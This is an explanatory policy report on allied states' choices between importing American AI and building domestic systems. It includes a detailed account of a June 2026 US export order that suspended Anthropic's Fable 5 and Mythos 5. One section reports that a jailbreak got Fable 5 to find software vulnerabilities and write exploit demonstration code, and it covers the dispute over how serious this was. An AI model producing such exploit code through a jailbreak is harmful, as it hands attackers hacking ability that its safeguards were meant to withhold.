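# Importing foreign AI or building it at home: competition and cooperation between allied states

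## What states can import, build or wait for

Governments are putting artificial intelligence into hospitals, tax offices and armed forces, and each must decide where to get it. Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come from a handful of American companies. US allies, meaning states with a defence treaty with the United States, can buy from those companies, or accept weaker systems or wait longer in exchange for more control.

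A health ministry that wants software to summarise patient records this winter can start using an American model now, over the internet. A domestic one may make more mistakes, or may not exist yet. Japan's Noetra, a venture selected by the country's industrial technology agency and funded by 44 companies and organisations, expects to have a model that handles several kinds of input around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around fiscal year 2030, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings. An army faces the same wait for a domestic model, and a foreign government might decide during a crisis whether the army's imported tools keep working. There is a precedent for such a disruption, since a US export order in June 2026 led the American company Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

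### The AI stack

Any AI service needs energy, chips, data centres, cloud, data, models and applications. These layers make up the AI stack, and control varies greatly between them.

Allies are most self-sufficient in energy, the bottom layer of the AI stack. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), names Norway and France among the countries whose power supply makes them attractive to data-centre builders. Cheap electricity brings in data centres but does not determine who owns the computers inside them.

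Chips are harder to build at home. American firms, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the leading AI processors, and Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply much of what that manufacturing needs, including wafers, memory and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Several of these supplies are chokepoints, which many buyers need and few suppliers provide, so a supplier can put pressure on buyers by withholding them. American export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners, also cover some chip-making equipment that other countries build with American technology. According to Brookings, Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so Japan's domestic model will depend on American hardware.

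A state can host data centres that a foreign company controls. Google announced in November 2025 that it would invest $6.4 billion in German cloud infrastructure between 2026 and 2029. The machines will be in Germany, but Google is an American company, so the United States is the supplier state, meaning the state whose law binds the provider. The same is true of the cloud layer, the service through which customers rent computing power, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead. These firms and others now sell local cloud regions and compliance packages. Song and colleagues call this "sovereignty as a service" and think it can deepen dependence while giving an appearance of control.

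Governments hold data that foreign developers lack, such as health records, archives and text in smaller languages. English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and Arabic less than 1 percent. A state can use this data to adapt a foreign model or train a domestic one. If it blocks all access to the data, few people can build anything with it.

Whoever holds an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model. The leading American companies generally keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves, but anyone can download and run open-weight models. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reports that nine of the ten highest-quality open models are Chinese. An ally that downloads a model to escape American control may therefore find that the best candidate comes from China, the country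 its defence planners worry about most.

Applications, the programs people use, are the least concentrated layer. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds Germany strong in manufacturing uses and Estonia in education. Skilled people, who can move between countries, matter at every layer.

### Four options

A government that wants an AI capability can buy API access, run foreign weights locally, train a domestic model, or wait.

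| Option | Where the model runs | What foreigners can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Buy API access | On the supplier's computers | The service itself, at any moment |
| Run foreign weights locally | On hardware under local control | New versions, and replacement chips |
| Train a domestic model | On hardware the developer chooses | Chips, and often cloud capacity |
| Wait | Nowhere yet | A later purchase, if the terms worsen |

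API access means that the buyer's software sends requests over the internet to a model running on the supplier's computers and gets answers back. This is the quickest way to get the newest version, and the buyer needs no data centre. But the buyer never holds the model's weights, so the supplier can change the model, raise the price or end the service.

Running foreign weights locally takes more work. The state needs its own compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) and people to keep it going. In return, the copy it holds goes on working if the supplier leaves. Local engineers can also train the model further on their own material. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, describes how Taiwan did this in a $7.4 million project that began in 2023, taking the American company Meta's open Llama models and adding Taiwanese government and media text. Singapore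 moved from one option to the other. It trained its first SEA-LION models, for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch, and then built the second set on Llama. (Taiwan and Singapore are US partners without a defence treaty, but the method is open to anyone.)

Training a domestic model means producing the weights at home from the start, but the work can still depend heavily on foreign parts. The Dutch GPT-NL project used a national supercomputer with Nvidia processors, while Japan's Fugaku-LLM was trained on processors from the Japanese firm Fujitsu. An American chip embargo would affect the two projects quite differently.

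Waiting can also be a policy if a government says what would end the wait. Australia's national science agency came close to doing so when it wrote, in a passage that Chavez quotes, that the country might need its own models if foreign ones became "too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way." Waiting without such conditions is harder to defend, since Song and colleagues are surely right that a state that adopts nothing forgoes the benefits of AI, whatever happens to its independence.

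A state can choose different options for different uses, depending on how much harm an interruption would do and how sensitive the data are. A health ministry could buy API access for drafting public leaflets, run an open-weight model on its own servers for patient records, and keep a weaker fallback model there in case the API supplier withdraws its model. An army might use API access to translate manuals but not to plan operations.

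Choices also differ by layer. France backs a domestic model company, Mistral, and has some chip-design firms of its own, but it still works with Nvidia and AMD. Song and colleagues describe three positions a state can take on a layer. It can *control* the layer by owning it or holding legal authority over it, *steer* it through regulation, purchasing and standards, or *depend* on outsiders. They divide dependent states into "makers", which negotiate joint development or technology transfer, and "takers", which adopt finished systems they can barely audit or modify. This second distinction is probably more useful to an ally that is going to import anyway, because its government can still change whether it is a maker or a taker.

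A shortage in one layer also limits what a country can do with the others. A country with its own model but no spare electricity cannot serve many users, and a country with its own model and ample electricity may still be unable to replace its processors.

### What counts as sovereign AI

Politicians usually discuss these choices under the name "sovereign AI", a state's effort to control some or all layers of the AI stack it relies on. Definitions differ on how much control is enough, and they have loosened over time.

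In 2024 Chavez described sovereign AI as a policy of having domestic actors develop, deploy and control models, infrastructure and data. In *Sovereign AI* (2024), an article published by the World Economic Forum, the aim is to "reduce reliance on foreign AI technologies" by developing capabilities at home. Others quote this as the Forum's own definition, although the page attributes the views to the author alone. Under both definitions success means a smaller foreign share, though the Forum article also recommends international cooperation.

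By January 2026 the World Economic Forum (2026) was defining AI sovereignty as the ability to shape, deploy and govern AI in line with a country's own values, through a mix of local investment and trusted partners. Its accompanying white paper, *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, calls this "strategic interdependence" and argues that governments confuse sovereignty with owning infrastructure. On this view, a country succeeds by being competitive and keeping operational control, so importing AI no longer counts as failure.

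The Tony Blair Institute goes furthest, in a paper by Song and colleagues that treats sovereignty as "agency and choice". In their view, a state succeeds if it can make deliberate decisions about AI, keep real alternatives open and preserve some capacity in case foreign access fails. In his foreword, Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, calls failure to use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. By that reasoning, a country could lose sovereignty by insisting on a weak domestic model.

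CSET proposes "partial sovereignty", a spectrum on which a state may be independent at one layer and reliant at another. It judges success by the state's own goals, which may be security and prosperity, control over its technology, or influence abroad, rather than by a single standard. In its view, France mainly seeks control and Singapore mainly seeks influence. A language model widely adopted abroad would be a success for Singapore even if it ran entirely on American chips.

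These differences affect which real arrangements qualify. Suppose the health ministry buys an American service and keeps an open-weight model on its own servers as a fallback. This wouldn't meet Chavez's definition, because a foreign company controls the model the ministry uses every day, but it may well meet the Blair Institute's. CSET would ask which layers matter to the ministry, and why.

The looser definitions of sovereignty are more realistic, because hardly any state could meet the strict ones. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) also treats sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, short of literal self-sufficiency. But the looser definitions are easier to satisfy on paper, because a government that signs a ten-year contract with one cloud company can call it a deliberate choice. A tougher test is what would still work if the supplier stopped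 providing service, and for how long. Song and colleagues partly accept this when they say that health care and national security need some domestic compute, though they add that advocates of sovereignty often overstate how much.

### How concentrated the resources are

Most allies cannot reach the scale that self-sufficiency in AI requires. The United States hosts around 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Song and colleagues. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent, most of which is in Europe. Only 32 countries have AI-specific data centres. These shares are rough estimates, because nobody has a full count of the world's AI chips.

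Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the global total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of these companies' machines are in allied states, so other states control less than the 10 percent of compute located outside the two big powers.

Private investment is even more lopsided. Stanford HAI puts the 2025 world total at $344.7 billion, of which American companies and projects drew $285.9 billion, or 83 percent. China drew $12.4 billion. Among US allies, the United Kingdom drew $5.9 billion, France $4.4 billion, Canada $4.3 billion, Germany $3.9 billion, South Korea $1.8 billion and Japan $1.1 billion. Europe as a whole drew $20.9 billion. These figures leave out government money, which matters most for China, where state-initiated funds put an estimated $184 billion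 into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Public money narrows the gap much less for Europe, where Stanford HAI traced about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up company guidance from October 2026 and puts four firms' capital spending for the year at $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Oracle forecasts another $70 billion for its financial year ending in May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*. That brings the five to roughly $800 billion, though Oracle's year does not match the others' and the companies define capital spending differently. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* corrected for the differing definitions by using financial filings, and projected $770 billion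 for 2026 if the earlier trend held.

Some of this spending pays for things other than AI equipment, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some goes into data centres abroad. But the first four firms spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about ten times Europe's private AI investment for the whole of 2025. The two measures cover different things, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large. An ally can still train a useful model for its own language or factories, though matching the American companies across the whole AI stack would be much harder.

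### Why allies compete as well as cooperate

If no ally can do this alone, allies have reason to pool resources, and they do cooperate up to a point. They share adversaries and gain from technical standards that let their systems work together. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all signed Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing for AI.

A data centre can only be in one place. Brookings finds that EU member states are competing over who hosts the computing, whose company leads, who pays and which country gets the jobs. Each government answers to its own voters and taxpayers, so a German minister would struggle to explain why German money built a cluster in France, even if the site was sensible.

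Talent works in a similar way. Chavez reported in 2024 that Canada justified its spending on computing partly by the fear that researchers and companies would otherwise move to rival hubs. Several other governments also want to be the hub. A researcher who moves from Toronto to London adds nothing to the alliance's total, though both governments will care about the move.

Bargaining position is the most direct source of division among allies, and between them and Washington. Song and colleagues advise governments to combine demand within their own countries and advertise it, because AI suppliers favour countries that look like large, organised customers. This is good advice for any one country, but if every ally follows it separately, they bid against each other for the same chips and the same attention from suppliers. The United States wants allies that are strong enough to be useful but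 still buy American technology. CSET observes that the United States can stay closely tied to allied AI systems through chips, cloud services and models even as those allies work toward greater autonomy. Washington benefits from keeping these ties, but they also give allies a reason to find other suppliers.

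## How the United States withdrew two models from foreign users in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Until then, allied governments had mostly treated the sudden loss of an American model as a planning scenario.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict filters against requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use such models to find and fix software flaws.

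Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

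Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at the company, the government told it at 1 p.m. Washington time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered people and companies in allied countries, foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

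The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide, even though Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to foreigners throughout, so most customers fell back to an earlier model.

### The dispute over the danger

The government's case began with the fact that Mythos and Fable 5 run on the same model. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because of its hacking ability, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards might give that ability to anyone with an account. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the products, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An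 administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, which is why the order named only Anthropic's.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then acted reluctantly. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained of "recklessness" and said the company's reaction had damaged trust. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on.

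Anthropic accepted that a bypass existed but denied that it mattered much. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic later found in tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everybody. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

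Anthropic ran those tests itself. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, also thought the response was disproportionate, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body, is responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

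On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about this particular jailbreak, which seems to have given attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The government's wider worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that enables a broad range of hacking abilities. Allied governments had no say in the dispute, though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

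### How access came back

Lutnick loosened the order in a second letter on 26 June (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), more than 100 companies and federal agencies qualified, all of them American. French companies therefore remained without access to Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at a listed American company could use it again.

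The listed organisations were trusted partners, meaning organisations the US government allows to use a restricted model, or a model that has not yet been publicly released. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of such partners, at the government's request. The US government later applied the idea more widely.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of its own, which offered government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry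 standard. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

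In Lutnick's letter, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane. The law firm sued over the order on a customer's behalf, so it is not a neutral source.

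### The legal basis

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally involves, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said they did not review this order and that the law did not require them to.

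Lutnick cited two authorities, according to the law firm analysis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
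- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that Act, allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The second authority, a rule about Russian military intelligence, fits the government's stated fear but is an odd basis for an order that also cuts off users such as a hospital in Toronto. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person regardless of country.

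Neither authority settles whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights could fit this rule, since they are the technology itself. But someone using a model through an API never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

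Commerce could answer in at least two ways. It could argue that access alone leaks part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it. Commerce could also argue that some of the model's replies are controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Working attack code might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this second argument could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

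Four House members from both parties also had doubts. On 18 June they asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for new technology controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and asked the court to cancel the order. The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and that losing access threatened its existence. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the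 court never decided whether API access is an export.

Commerce can therefore try the same theory again. The executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the scheme.

### What allies said and asked for

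Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke the day before allied leaders met for the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15–17 June. "Nobody has done anything wrong," he said, but countries would be wrong not to build alternatives and diversify, according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). He treated the cutoff as a result of relying on too few suppliers and did not ask Washington for anything in that speech.

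A European Commission spokesman said that security measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restriction for everyone than for one ally.

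Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host of the summit, wanted something between the two. He said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington kept cutting off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also explored giving foreign users access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). This would have given allies access while keeping the models from hostile states, though organisations outside the scheme would still have had none.

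The summit produced few binding commitments. In his closing remarks, Macron said that the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share security findings, and that ministers would meet in September (G7 Information Centre, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). None of the nine statements the leaders adopted was about frontier models. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) explains that France had designed the agenda to avoid subjects on which the United States would not engage.

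Allied pressure probably did not end the restrictions. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick's first list of approved users still included no foreign organisation. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that Trump's tone did soften at Evian, but after he met Amodei. The negotiations that visibly produced results were between the US government and Anthropic.

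### How much harm allies suffered

There is little evidence of concrete harm abroad. The Next Web's report on the British request says that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled, but does not name any. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and those that did could go back to an older model. The most detailed public complaint came from Legion, an American company.

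The Next Web lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access to Anthropic's models. But the outlet's earlier article, *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, describes ENISA as still in talks over an offer to join Project Glasswing. ENISA probably lost a tool it had been promised but was not yet using. Such a delay could still hinder people trying to fix software flaws before attackers find them.

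Damage to trust is easier to document, at least among those who speak publicly. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the cutoff with the 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened while he was acting commerce secretary. President Obama then reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people abroad and led foreign customers to look for other suppliers. Kerry argues that the June order likewise treated allies as adversaries, and that it undercut the administration's plan to export American AI.

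Allies have a particular grievance because the order applied to foreigners and put a British ministry in the same category as a Chinese one. Americans also lost the models for the first two weeks, but only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. When the government began restoring access on 26 June, it started with American organisations. The restoration is probably a better guide than the worldwide shutdown to how allies would fare in another restriction.

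The episode may also have been shorter because American users lost access too. An American customer sued, security experts at American firms protested, and members of Congress demanded explanations. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could let American users keep access, and many of these people would have less reason to object. Some domestic pressure would remain, because the companies would still lose foreign revenue and the work of their foreign staff, but allies should not assume that the next cutoff would also end in 18 days.

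The order grew out of a security scare and a bad relationship between Anthropic and the US government, and was not a punishment of any ally. The government had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Either way, good relations with Washington did not protect allies from the effects of a dispute they had no part in.

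### Other ways access can end

An export order is one of several ways a foreign customer can lose access to a model, and some of the others involve no government.

| How access ends | Who decides | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | US Commerce Department | A licence, or withdrawal of the order |
| Sanctions | US president and Treasury | A licence, or an end to the sanctions |
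| Supplier's own decision | The company | A change of mind, or a new contract |
| Higher price or stricter filters | The company | More money, or exemption from the filters |
| Outage | Nobody | Repairs |

Sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners. They fit online services more clearly than export controls do, since American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", and the *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests a model's replies might count as such. A treaty ally is much less likely to face sanctions than to be hit by a broad export order like the one in June.

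Suppliers also withdraw access themselves. Anthropic had revoked a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls, a source close to the company said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A customer that loses access this way has to negotiate with the supplier, and the customer's government may have little influence over the outcome.

Changes to prices and filters can make a service much less useful without ending it. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy usage credits. The new filter also sent some ordinary coding work to a weaker model. RUSI's *AI cyber tools’ exploding costs and guardrails leave European companies ‘bewildered’* (2026), a July article with comment from the British defence institute, describes European firms struggling with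 both problems. A ministry with a fixed annual budget could lose practical use of a model this way while its contract remained in force.

Buyers' contracts usually cover outages. The supplier typically gives credits for a short one, and the customer may cancel after a very long one. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day suspension fell between the two. It advises customers to negotiate separate terms for government-ordered shutdowns, including notice, lower fees and help moving to another model. Such terms would recover some of a hospital's money, but the hospital would still need another model to keep working during the shutdown.

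## How US policy decides which allies get chips and models

An ally's risk of another shutdown like the one in June depends on American policy, which has changed several times since January 2025. The US government publishes its rules on chips, but access to the newest models depends more on an unpublished framework and letters to individual companies, so allies have a harder time planning for it.

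### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, could buy unlimited advanced chips, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. About 120 countries would have had a cap on their purchases, and adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy no advanced chips. The rule also extended export controls to model weights and set security standards for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

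Membership of both NATO and the EU did not guarantee a country a place in the top tier. The trade publication Evertiq lists Portugal, Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia among the restricted countries, which also included the three Baltic states. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of damage to the three countries' AI industries. Goods normally move freely inside that market, so a cap on Poland but not on Germany would have given data-centre builders a reason to choose Germany. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk.

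The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule. One reason, according to a release in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *News and Updates* (2026), was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but took 18 months to publish either. An investor planning a Polish data centre during that time faced no cap, but could not know whether the replacement would impose one.

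### The AI Exports Program

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 prioritized both exporting the American AI stack and strengthening export controls. An executive order issued with it required the Commerce Department to help companies sell "full-stack" packages abroad, and Commerce set up the American AI Exports Program to do so.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a package to cover five layers: hardware (including cloud services and networking), data pipelines, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or defence. A group of companies led by an American firm offers the package. Americans must normally own at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing and related services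 in the United States, which may be hard to achieve while Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors. A package that falls short can still qualify if Commerce decides it serves the national interest. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot join.

Allied companies can join, but the leading roles are mostly closed to them. In exceptional cases Commerce may accept a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" as the main hardware supplier or the provider of the models, but only in a package for that company's home country. France's Mistral could therefore supply the models in a package for France but could not use this exception in one for Poland. Open-weight models have another way in. An American company can put an ally's open-weight model into a package for any market, as long as the American company handles deployment, security and support. Mistral's technology might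 then reach Poland, though an American firm would do much of the work that the customer pays for. (Newspapers also use "national champions" for the American companies in the programme, as in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*.)

Buyers may get help with the cost. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced new financing programmes through the World Bank, the US Export-Import Bank and the US development finance agency. He also announced a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help partner countries use AI in public services. Companies can ask for loans, guarantees, equity investment or insurance against political risk, but selection for the programme guarantees neither this support nor an export licence. Commerce could therefore refuse a licence for a package that American diplomats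 are promoting.

Industry groups submitted 78 applications by the end-of-June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November Commerce selected 33 packages, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The selected companies get government help with marketing but not a contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. A second route, due to open on 30 November, is for companies that already have a specific foreign deal in view. They need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This route will probably suit allies better, since many already have some of the layers and want help with the rest.

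No sale of one of these packages to a treaty ally appears to have been announced so far. Most of the deals Washington has concluded are between governments. One with India covers regulation and digital infrastructure, and one with Japan partly concerns materials needed for AI.

The most concrete deal is with the United Arab Emirates, a US partner without a defence treaty. In July 2026 Commerce approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers without a licence, under a framework the two countries signed in May 2025. The Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match this with investment in American data infrastructure. Commerce also cited the country's support for US security interests and its commitment to preventing diversion of the technology. Approved Emirati buyers got better terms than the Diffusion Rule would have given Poland.

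Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. It is too early to judge the results, but the first selection does not resolve the criticism, since Microsoft and IBM had large foreign businesses long before the programme existed. The Atlantic Council objects that purely American packages will put off allies who fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" to win a diplomatic dispute, and it recommends combining American and allied technology. The National Champion provision goes some way towards this, but a Polish government worried about American control would gain little from a package in which the chips, cloud and models were all American.

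### Who gets a new model first

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order that shut down Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets out who gets access first to frontier models that could help hackers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any release to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. General release comes later.

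The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage may last. An ally outside the scheme could therefore wait well over 30 days after American officials first get a model. The stated purpose of choosing partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order, on wider access to security tools, gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of who should benefit, but has no equivalent provision for allied governments or their hospitals.

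Participation is officially voluntary for developers. Trump's order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, and Just Security argued that such a requirement would need a statutory basis, which the order did not claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to participate, which would leave gaps in the government's oversight.

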